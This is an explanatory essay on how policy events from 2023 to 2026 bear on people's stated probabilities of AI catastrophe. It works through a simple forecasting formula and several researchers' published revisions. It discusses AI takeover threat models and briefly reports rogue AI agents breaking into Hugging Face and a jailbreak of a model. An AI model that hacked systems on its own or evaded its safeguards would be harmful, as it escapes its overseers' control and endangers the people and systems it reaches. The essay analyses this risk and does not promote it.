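# Political events as reasons for revising the probability of AI catastrophe

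## The estimates and the political events

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some comparably irreversible catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term began as a dark joke among rationalists, an online community with a taste for putting numbers on beliefs. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and several well-known researchers began to warn the public. Heads of AI companies, academics and journalists have since given a figure, and so has Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (about 15 percent). The answers cover nearly the whole scale. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said less than 0.01 percent in 2024. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says at least 99.9 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of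 the Claude models, said 25 percent in September 2025.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are judgments, because there are no past cases to calculate it from. Some people have said they revised their estimates because of what governments did. The usual account, based on their remarks, is that the government response of 2023 lowered some estimates and the US turn toward acceleration in 2025 raised others. Assessing that account requires knowing which changes count as changes of estimate and what else was happening in the same months.

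### Why two figures seldom compare

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, published several estimates together in April 2023. He put about 20 percent on an AI takeover, and about 50 percent on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could fairly be called his "p(doom)", so a journalist who reports the larger one makes him appear more than twice as worried as the smaller one would.

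Differences in deadlines make estimates at least as hard to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Other people give 10 percent for the century. If the danger were the same every year, which few forecasters believe, a 10 percent risk per decade would leave about a 46 percent chance of surviving the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 (0.9 to the power 7.4). The risk by 2100 would therefore be about 54 percent. Many forecasters expect most of the danger to fall in the years when AI first overtakes people, but "10 percent" can still express very different levels of worry.

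Then there are the assumptions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI institute, gave 50 percent in October 2026 on the assumption that someone creates artificial superintelligence. That is a conditional estimate, a probability given some stated premise. A reader who thinks superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving would turn it into 30 percent, plus whatever risk comes from weaker systems. The premise can also be political, as in "if no further regulation is passed". An all-things-considered estimate, by contrast, already includes the speaker's guess about how governments and companies will respond. Most people who give a number in an interview don't mention which kind it is. (Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has used "all things considered" in another sense. In June 2024 he gave more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20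 percent once he allowed for colleagues who disagree with him.)

A group's estimate can depend on whether the mean or the median is reported. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their mean answer was 14.4 percent, nearly three times the median of 5 percent.

Critics conclude that p(doom) is useless as a measure of risk, and that quoting one mostly signals that the speaker belongs to a group that takes the subject seriously. This seems right as an objection to tables that rank famous people by their estimates. It is a weaker objection to comparing one person's estimates from two dates, provided the person had the same question in mind both times.

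### What counts as a revision

A revision is documented when the same person gave an earlier number, a later number and a reason for the change. For example, someone who said 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025, and who attributed the increase to the new US government's policy, meets this standard. If someone said in 2025 only that events in Washington had left him gloomier, his remark would still be some evidence, but it would not meet the standard because "gloomier" could mean two percentage points or thirty.

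The reason for a revision has to come from the speaker, because timing alone doesn't show why an estimate changed. If a researcher's estimate rises in the spring of 2025, a commentator can pick almost any event of the preceding months as the cause. Two different numbers also don't establish a revision if the outcome or deadline changed between them, or if the later number falls within an earlier range. A person who once said "5 to 50 percent" and now says "30 percent" may not have changed their estimate.

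In this report, a policy event is a public act by one or more governments that bears on AI. Laws, executive orders, summits, new institutes and election results all qualify. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not strictly qualify, since researchers and executives signed it, but it belongs in the chronology because people who describe the political response of 2023 usually start with it.

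### Two columns of events

Governments responded quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the order as requiring companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing new models. Days later governments met at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies for testing advanced models.

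Governments reversed much of this in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and issued a replacement three days later. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The July Action Plan treats AI as a race for global dominance and rests on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a summary on the government's AI website. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Its main terms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), are a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge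 those laws and a loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors of both parties objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, who said that an executive order can't block states.

| Date | Policy events | Technical events |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
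| May 30, 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on AI | |
| November 1–2, 2023 | Bletchley summit; UK and US announce safety institutes | |
| August 1, 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| September 12, 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | |
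| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | DeepSeek releases R1, an open reasoning model |
| February 11, 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | |
| February 14, 2025 | UK renames its institute | |
| June 3, 2025 | US renames its institute | |
| July 23, 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | |
| February 2026 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | |
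| Spring 2026 | | Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview to a few companies |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary model review | |
| Mid-June 2026 | US puts export controls on two Anthropic models | |
| June 30, 2026 | US lifts the controls | |
| July 2026 | | AI agents break into Hugging Face |
| Late September 2026 | US and China agree on an AI dialogue | |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | |
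| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| December 3, 2026 | Officials and Accord companies set deadlines | |

The right-hand column is short, but its events make it hard to attribute most changes in the estimates to politics alone. GPT-4 came out before the government response of 2023, so anyone who revised their estimate that year had seen both a startling new model and a burst of official activity. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived between the two political turns. Anyone whose estimate rose between late 2023 and mid-2025 had therefore seen both those models and the reversal in Washington. Both columns also have an entry for January 20, 2025.

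The usual account seldom includes two of the events in the table. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, took effect in the middle of the period when policy had supposedly gone quiet. Trump won the election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, so attentive forecasters had eleven weeks' notice of the revocation.

### The partial turn of 2026

The political events of early 2026 resembled those of the year before. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude (Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In March, the White House proposed what it called a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Administration officials were also pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own AI safety bills.

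The government then came to see Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a threat to national security because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer attributes the government's subsequent change in position to this one model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the institute whose name had included the word "safety" until the year before.

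The June 2 order made this a general scheme. Developers may submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and agencies are to build a classified process for assessing them. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported the order as a break with earlier policy. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) goes further, saying it exceeded any previous federal intervention in the industry. That seems too strong, since the scheme is voluntary and Biden's order had instructed companies to test and report.

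Two weeks later, officials asked Amodei to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models. The administration then put both under export controls without Anthropic's agreement, and the company, which could not screen out foreign users in real time, shut off public access everywhere. On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted US companies, agencies and laboratories, and on June 30 it dropped the controls while reserving the right to reconsider. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations at the White House's request.

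Within a month, an administration that had come into office opposing AI regulation had taken one company's models off the market and narrowed the release of another's. Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 Action Plan, complained that the approval requirements changed constantly and were a secret "even to the administration itself". A forecaster could read the events of June 2026 as evidence that the US government will act when a model frightens it, which would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, or as evidence that it has no procedure for doing so, which would raise it.

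Reasons for revising an estimate can also be hard to sort into "policy" and "technology". If Platformer is right about Mythos, the June order resulted from technical news, so a person who revised their estimate that month could cite either the order or the news and be describing much the same event.

The turn was also only partial. That June, Trump also signed a memorandum to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. By early September, the US had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), while members of Congress were proposing an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the summer's hacks by rogue models.

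The worst of those hacks was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to read the audits. Trump called this "self-policing" and, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, "morally binding", since it has no formal means of enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" since June. This is fair as a description of the obligations' strength, but their subject matter had moved closer to the risks that p(doom) estimates concern. June's measures dealt mainly with people who might misuse a model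 to attack computers. The Accord's signatories also promised to track the alignment of their models (whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend) and to keep them from hacking into systems on their own.

The same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The US institute therefore took its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 16 the renamed institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over their recent security incidents. A new interagency body, the Super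 Intelligence Force, had 120 days to report on risks and opportunities.

Diplomacy also advanced a little. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, though The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who doubted whether anyone had defined an "incident" or decided who would staff each end of the channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that their November meeting in Shenzhen brought promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its rules on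 Chinese access to advanced chips.

The midterms are the hardest of these events to interpret. By December 1 Democrats held at least 259 House seats to 173 and led the Senate 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see something like a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names high prices, the Iran war and corruption as voters' main frustrations. Both can be true, and a voter angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill has not asked for a law on runaway AI. Still, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November, and Representative Lori Trahan began reworking her frontier AI bill to let stricter state laws stand. Trump has vowed to veto what a Democratic Congress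 sends him.

That leaves the Accord as the nearest thing to a national rule for now. On December 3, officials and the six companies set deadlines for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January.

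## How a political event can change a probability of catastrophe

At the end of December 2026 forecasters will learn whether six AI companies have hired the outside auditors they promised. The news gives someone a good reason to change her p(doom) only if she thinks such audits make a catastrophe less likely, or if it tells her something about what governments will do later. A short formula sets out the connection:

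P = A × [q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0]

P is her all-things-considered estimate, and A is the chance that someone builds dangerous AI within the period she has in mind. If someone does, q is the chance of effective policy, meaning government action that would lower the risk, not just attention, speeches or promises. Once dangerous AI exists, the chance of catastrophe is r1 with effective policy and r0 without it.

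If A = 0.8, q = 0.3, r1 = 0.1 and r0 = 0.4, the bracket is 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 24.8 percent. These numbers are invented, because few people who publish a p(doom) also publish its parts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for combining judgments about timelines, alignment and governments into one figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components of its own and uses rough guesses for them, because there were no known expert estimates.

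| What changes | A | q | r1 | r0 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 24.8% |
| Effective policy becomes likelier | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20.0% |
| Effective policy becomes less likely | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 29.6% |
| Effective policy becomes impossible | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 32.0% |
| Development speeds up | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 27.9% |
| Development speeds up and effective policy becomes less likely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 33.3% |
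| AI looks more dangerous on technical grounds | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30.4% |

### How far policy alone can move an estimate

In this example, a ten-point change in q moves the estimate by 2.4 points. Even if the forecaster decides that effective policy has no chance, her estimate rises only to 32 percent. So if she went from 25 to 40 percent in 2025 and cited the change of government, that would explain only part of the increase. She must also have come to think that dangerous AI is more likely to arrive, or that it is more dangerous when it does.

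If someone loses all hope of effective policy, her probability of catastrophe can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability she previously gave to effective policy. This limit holds whatever her other estimates are, and it is reached only if effective policy would have removed the danger completely. Someone who doubled her estimate for this reason alone must therefore have thought effective policy at least as likely as not, which seems a high expectation of governments in 2024.

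Technical news can raise the estimate as much as political news can, with a smaller change in the input. If r0 goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the estimate rises to 30.4 percent. For political news to produce the same rise, q would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.07.

People who think policy makes little difference should hardly change their estimates in response to political news. If r1 is 0.35 instead of 0.1, the estimate starts at 30.8 percent, and cutting q from 0.3 to 0.1 raises it only to 31.6 percent. A pessimist can hold this view because she thinks no ordinary law would make alignment solvable, and an optimist can hold it because she thinks companies will solve alignment anyway.

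The news should matter most to people who think AI is extremely dangerous and governments can stop it. *The Problem*, an essay that says what AI labs are building is likely to cause human extinction, also argues that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert it. If r0 is 0.95 and q is 0.1, with the other values unchanged, the estimate is 69.2 percent. Raising q to 0.3 then lowers the estimate by almost 14 points, while the same change lowers it by less than 5 in the original example.

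One reader who replied to Paul Christiano's April 2023 estimates put the risk above 95 percent if governance failed, and concluded that any revisions would come entirely from changes in the chance that governance succeeded. The world's handling of COVID had given the reader a big reason for pessimism, and some of the reactions to that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development gave a small reason for hope. But the reader counted governance as failing whenever it was insufficient for the actual danger, and almost any law would be insufficient if a small team could build superintelligence in secret. A discovery about algorithms could therefore lower the reader's probability that governance succeeds even if no government had acted, so a revision attributed to policy might have a technical cause.

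How much a law or a summit should change q depends on how much more likely the event was in a world on course for effective policy than in a world that isn't. To raise q from 0.3 to 0.5, the event has to be about 2.3 times as likely in the world on course for effective policy, and to lower q from 0.3 to 0.1, it has to be nearly four times as likely in the other world. A minister's speech about safety should barely change q, since ministers give such speeches in both worlds. Weak laws are harder to assess. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* supports an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and argues that light-touch rules are easier to pass but can't do much directly about extinction. On that view, a new testing requirement matters mainly as a sign that governments may do more later.

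### Slowing and speeding development

Policy can also change A. For example, faster permits for data centers could lead dangerous AI to arrive before a deadline it would otherwise have missed. If A rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while q falls to 0.1, the estimate reaches 33.3 percent, which is above the limit when only q changes. The US turn of 2025 could have both raised A and lowered q, so someone who cites "acceleration" may report a larger rise in their estimate than someone who cites only the loss of safety rules, and may be right to do so.

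How much a faster pace raises A depends on the forecast's deadline. A forecaster considering the whole century may already put A close to 1, so a faster pace would add little to it. But the faster pace could still raise r0 by leaving less time for safety work.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ties the risk of AI takeover to political will and the time it allows for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years, and he puts the risk at 7 percent. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little backing. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75 percent.

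The formula's split into "effective" and "not effective" is crude compared with this ladder, since most political events would move the world by one rung at most. But the plans differ greatly in risk. If dangerous AI were certain to arrive, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the takeover estimate by 6.8 points. Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. If he is right, much of the variation in risk is among the rungs below those where governments get involved.

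### Why expected events change little

Anyone who has estimated q has already factored in a guess about future politics, so her estimate should change little if an event she expected happens.

Joe Carlsmith, then a philosopher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained the principle with a technical example in a May 2023 essay. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 42 percent, and she shouldn't wait until she sees the model to worry. Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. He had once put the risk by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent, which implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 percent if he saw such systems. He realized that he would be much more worried than that.

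The same reasoning applies to an election. Suppose the result is equally likely to move q to 0.5 or to 0.1. The estimate will then be 20 or 29.6 percent, which average to 24.8 percent, the same as the current estimate. If the forecaster expected to average 27 percent after the election, she should say 27 percent now. The beliefs of someone who updates correctly form a martingale, a sequence in which the average of the possible next values equals the present one. Alexander Pruss (2023) builds a short proof on this property. If every possible next value were higher than today's, the average would be higher too, so the forecaster can't be certain that her next update will be upward.

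A forecaster can still be fairly sure which way new evidence will move her probability. Carlsmith points out that someone who is 99 percent sure that a candidate has won should be 99 percent sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident. Her expected confidence stays the same, because the 1 percent chance of a huge fall balances the 99 percent chance of a tiny rise.

Suppose that after the November 2024 election, an attentive forecaster thought President Trump was 90 percent likely to revoke Biden's executive order. She put q at 0.28 if he revoked it and 0.48 if he kept it, for a weighted average of 0.3. When he revoked the order, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe should have risen from 24.8 to 25.3 percent. If he had kept it, her estimate should have fallen to 20.5 percent. In December she could be nearly certain that she would be more worried in January, but only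 by half a point. Her estimate should have jumped sharply on inauguration day only if something else surprised her or she hadn't taken the campaign promise seriously.

Deadlines can also make an estimate drift slowly. Pruss discusses a puzzle by Alan Hájek in which a cable technician is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Once part of the morning has passed without a visit, the afternoon looks more likely, and the customer knew beforehand that there would be a time when it did. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks Congress may pass a strong law by some date should grow much less worried if the law passes and slightly more worried each month it doesn't, so her estimate could rise for a year without any bad news.

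Carlsmith also says that nobody should think their estimate more than 50 percent likely to ever double, or more than 10 percent likely to ever rise tenfold. This is the 1/(1 − q) limit again, since the loss of effective policy can double an estimate only if that loss was at most 50 percent likely. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9 percent or more, should give at most a 10 percent chance to it ever falling to 99 percent or lower, whatever governments do.

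All of this describes an ideal forecaster. People disagree about whether the 2023 government response was predictable, and real forecasters' estimates may change more than any series of news could justify.

### Estimates with and without a policy response

Unusually, Christiano gave both kinds of estimate, all-things-considered and conditional, in the same discussion. In April 2023, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides this into 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that AI builds later. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, with takeover accounting for 11 points. A reader asked whether the numbers assumed that nobody would try to prevent these outcomes, and was told that they were all-things-considered estimates.

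Christiano then said that with "no policy effort whatsoever" to avoid a takeover, he would perhaps put the chance at 50 percent, compared with his 22 percent given realistic efforts. He soon corrected the comparison figure to 15 percent, because the 50 percent covered only takeover by systems that humans build. If the lack of effort lasted indefinitely, he thought the chance of eventual takeover was more like 80 to 90 percent.

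He therefore expected these efforts to lower the risk by about 35 percentage points, more than twice the 15 percent that remained. Someone else who put the risk at 50 percent "without regulation" might agree with him completely, but a headline comparing the two figures would make them seem to disagree.

That gap is also the most that Christiano's estimate for human-built systems could rise if human effort proved disappointing, and one government's change of policy would justify only part of that increase. He thought that companies might avoid a takeover because they want to make a good product. He also considered "no policy effort" seriously ambiguous, since there is no clear line between voluntary measures and regulation. If a political reversal eliminated a fifth of the expected benefit of human effort, his estimate would rise from 15 percent to 22 percent.

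Readers probably wouldn't notice a change of that size in Christiano's published numbers. He warned that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without any new evidence, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, would stop exchanging these numbers. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he argues that "you want action-conditional doom" and suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader of the post correctly objected that every policy leaves some probability of extinction (in the formula, r1 isn't zero), so the question needs a target such as 10 percent or 1 percent. But Yudkowsky's phrase also points to a problem with conditional estimates. Governments tend to act when something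 frightens them, so a world in which they never act may be one in which AI gave them little reason to. The risk in that world could be much lower than the risk of repealing the rules in a world where AI is frightening. Someone choosing a policy needs the second figure, but a forecaster who reports her estimate "if no regulation passes" may have given the first.

### Low estimates that may already assume regulation

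People on both sides of the regulation debate quote p(doom) figures as evidence. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median answer for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less, and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. The lower answers may seem to suggest that strict rules are unnecessary.

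A reader of Hanania's newsletter called that inference "obviously invalid". Some of the optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to prevent the disaster by banning or curbing the technology. The worked example supports this objection. With q at 0.9 and everything else unchanged, the estimate is 10.4 percent, close to the survey's middle answer, but the forecaster still thinks the risk would be 32 percent without effective policy. Citing her 10 percent as a reason to oppose that policy would be circular, because the estimate depends on her expecting the policy to be in place.

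The reader didn't say how many optimists reason this way, and the argument can't explain every low estimate. Yann LeCun's was below 0.01 percent. With A = 0.8 and r0 = 0.4, he would have to be about 99.97 percent sure of effective policy and also believe that it removes the danger entirely. It is far more likely that he thinks the risk is tiny with or without regulation, in which case his estimate can fairly be cited against new rules, though it may still be wrong. An argument from a high estimate can be circular too. A forecaster at 60 percent who expects governments to do nothing hasn't shown that acting would be useless. Using any of these figures in an argument about regulation requires knowing the forecaster's r0, which surveys that ask only for the total don't provide.

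### When regulation raises the risk

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously think regulation could increase it, instead of reducing it or making no difference. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes this case in four short stories, which are meant to illustrate patterns rather than predict events.

In one story, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's alarming capabilities, but her manager makes her spend her time on a regulator's complaint that the model has become worse at recognizing faces with tattoos and piercings. In another, the regulator rejects a harmless experiment on how models work but approves huge computing runs for large AI companies and defense contractors, whose applications fit its forms. In a third, the United States bans advanced AI in a panic. Research moves to countries such as India and China, and within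 one to four years the danger returns, further from anyone who cares about alignment. In the last, a licensing law shuts down open models and leaves three companies producing more than half of American manufactured goods.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* adds that companies may pass off a dangerous new model as a small update to avoid the cost of certification, and compares this to Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX 8.

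These mechanisms don't all reverse the sign. Paperwork that takes up a safety team's time might only make a law less useful, which brings r1 closer to r0. Driving research abroad or concentrating it in a few companies could push r1 above r0, and then political news has the opposite effect on the estimate. For someone who holds this view, q is the chance of serious regulation, since she doesn't think it effective. If she sets r1 at 0.5 and r0 at 0.4, lowering q from 0.3 to 0.1 takes her estimate from 34.4 to 32.8 percent, so reading about the revocation of Biden's order could make her feel slightly safer.

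One commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* gave the usual reply, that regulation often misfires but worlds without it are "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that he didn't think the advocates had thought very much about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, or about how it might make extinction more likely. He also distrusts arguments for trying something terrible on the grounds that everything else is worse. He reasons that if most paths lead to disaster, the best hope is that our picture of the world is wrong, in which case a drastic intervention could spoil a good outcome.

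Ngo's point is a reason to choose carefully which laws to pass. It doesn't show that laws in general do harm, and the four stories are thought experiments unsupported by measurements. The story about a national ban has little bearing on Biden's order, which called for tests and reports.

Many forecasters probably think regulation could either lower or raise the risk, so their formula needs a third case. Suppose a forecaster gives effective policy a 30 percent chance and harmful regulation a 10 percent chance, with a risk of 0.5 under harmful regulation and the other numbers as before. Her estimate is 25.6 percent. Then a scandal makes strong legislation much more likely, and she raises effective policy to 40 percent and harmful regulation to 30 percent. The chance of serious government action rises from 40 to 70 percent, but her estimate falls by less than a percentage point, to 24.8 percent.

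## Personal estimates after the government response of 2023

Around the end of 2023, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked readers how the year's developments in AI had changed their minds. One commenter's p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, had fallen from around 30 percent to around 25 percent. The main reason was that GPT-4 had caused governments to take AI seriously, which the commenter hadn't predicted.

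The commenter's timelines (expected dates for advanced AI) hadn't changed, and the only new ability of GPT-4 that had really surprised the commenter was handling more than text. The commenter called the official reaction a "double surprise" because the model had evidently startled governments far more than the commenter. In the formula for p(doom), the commenter left A unchanged and raised q, the chance of effective policy.

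But the word "mainly" allows for other reasons. The commenter had also become less worried about misalignment over the next five years and more worried about misuse, because language models didn't seem to act as agents unless someone set them up to. The commenter was also about to join Britain's AI Safety Institute. That needn't have biased the estimate, but people who join a new institute usually expect it to be useful.

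How far q had to rise depends on how much of the danger effective policy would remove. Going from 30 to 25 percent takes a sixth off the estimate. If nothing but q changes, the new value follows from the old one:

| Share of the risk that effective policy removes | New q if q was 10% | New q if q was 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 31% | 47% |
| Half | 42% | 58% |
| A quarter | 75% | 92% |

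Even a "slight" revision requires a fairly large change of mind about governments. Someone who began at 30 percent and thinks effective policy would remove all the danger must think the events of 2023 were about 1.7 times as likely if the world is on course for such policy as if it isn't. That seems reasonable for a year in which governments held a summit on a subject they had said little about before. If effective policy would remove only a quarter of the danger, the events would have to be about 26 times as likely, and no summit is evidence that strong.

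Another person in the same thread gave a similar account without figures. The shift in the Overton window (the range of opinions that people can voice respectably) had lowered this person's p(doom), but only moderately, because timelines were also looking shorter. They had also stopped worrying that AI safety researchers were all "cranks", now that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, had backed the researchers' concerns. That endorsement ought to have pushed their p(doom) up, because support from eminent scientists makes it more likely that the danger is real.

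### A fall and a rise from the same news

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, made a larger revision in 2023. He gave his p(doom) as 70 percent in an online discussion, and a reader who remembered a recent figure of 85 percent asked what had happened. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but warned that his p(doom) was much less stable than his views on timelines.

His reasons were mostly about people outside government. Hinton and Bengio had said they were worried. The public and elites had responded better than he expected to that spring's open letter calling for a pause and to Yudkowsky's podcast appearances, although he thought both were "incompetently executed". The big AI companies had repeated that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. People inside OpenAI were pushing for more focus on these issues. He had also seen some encouraging research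 on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Kokotajlo described three futures. In one bad future, AI companies would unite in denying the danger, and governments would believe them until it was too late. He thought the world was on track to rule this out. In the bad future he considered most likely, governments would regulate AI but gain no significant time, perhaps because companies would weaken the rules or because everyone would remember the race with China when it was time to slow down. In a good future, regulation would keep people from building the dangerous kinds of AI for years, which had begun to look somewhat more likely to him.

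Ruling out corporate denial can't explain the whole rise in his estimate of the chance of a good outcome, from 15 to 30 percent. Ruling out one future doubles the probability of the others only if that future had a probability of 50 percent. He thought denial was less likely than weak regulation, and the two together couldn't exceed 85 percent, so denial had a probability below 50 percent. Good regulation must therefore also have become more likely relative to weak regulation, or the technical research accounted for some of the rise.

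Kokotajlo also guessed that about two thirds of his remaining hope, or 20 percentage points, rested on humans agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. If the other ten points hadn't changed, such an agreement had previously accounted for only 5 points. A fourfold increase is a lot to attribute to warnings and a friendly reception, and the true increase was probably smaller, since he credited alignment research with part of the fall in his probability of catastrophe. Bad news about AI development barely affected his estimate, because he had already expected large companies to start racing, and progress so far matched a scenario he had written in which AI takes over in 2027.

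One reader of this explanation agreed that things were going better than their median prediction, but their p(doom) had risen instead. Much of their hope had rested on two especially good futures that now seemed to be ruled out. In one, AI progress would stall before reaching human level. In the other, humanity would handle the risk unusually well, which by this stage would have meant serious efforts by companies to avoid a race, fully worked-out proposals for regulation, and wide concern about dangers other than takeover.

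This sounds paradoxical, but the arithmetic works. Suppose a forecaster gives humanity a 55 percent chance of responding terribly, with a risk of catastrophe of 80 percent, a 15 percent chance of a middling response, with a risk of 70 percent, and a 30 percent chance of an excellent response, with a risk of 10 percent. Her estimate is 57.5 percent. She then learns that the response will be middling. That beats her median expectation, but her estimate rises to 70 percent, because a middling response is barely safer than a terrible one and she has lost the excellent one. (The numbers are invented.)

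Kokotajlo replied that this made sense, and that by 2021 he had basically decided both good futures were very unlikely. The reader gave no numbers for the revision, and part of it came from losing hope of a technical wall. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any rule that government activity lowers estimates. The same months disappointed the reader and encouraged Kokotajlo, mainly because they had started with different expectations.

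### Barnett's argument about an inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett (2023) made the broadest argument that the events of 2023 should change people's minds. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on November 1, the first day of the Bletchley summit, he argued that many stories of AI catastrophe rested on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and that those events had shown it to be false.

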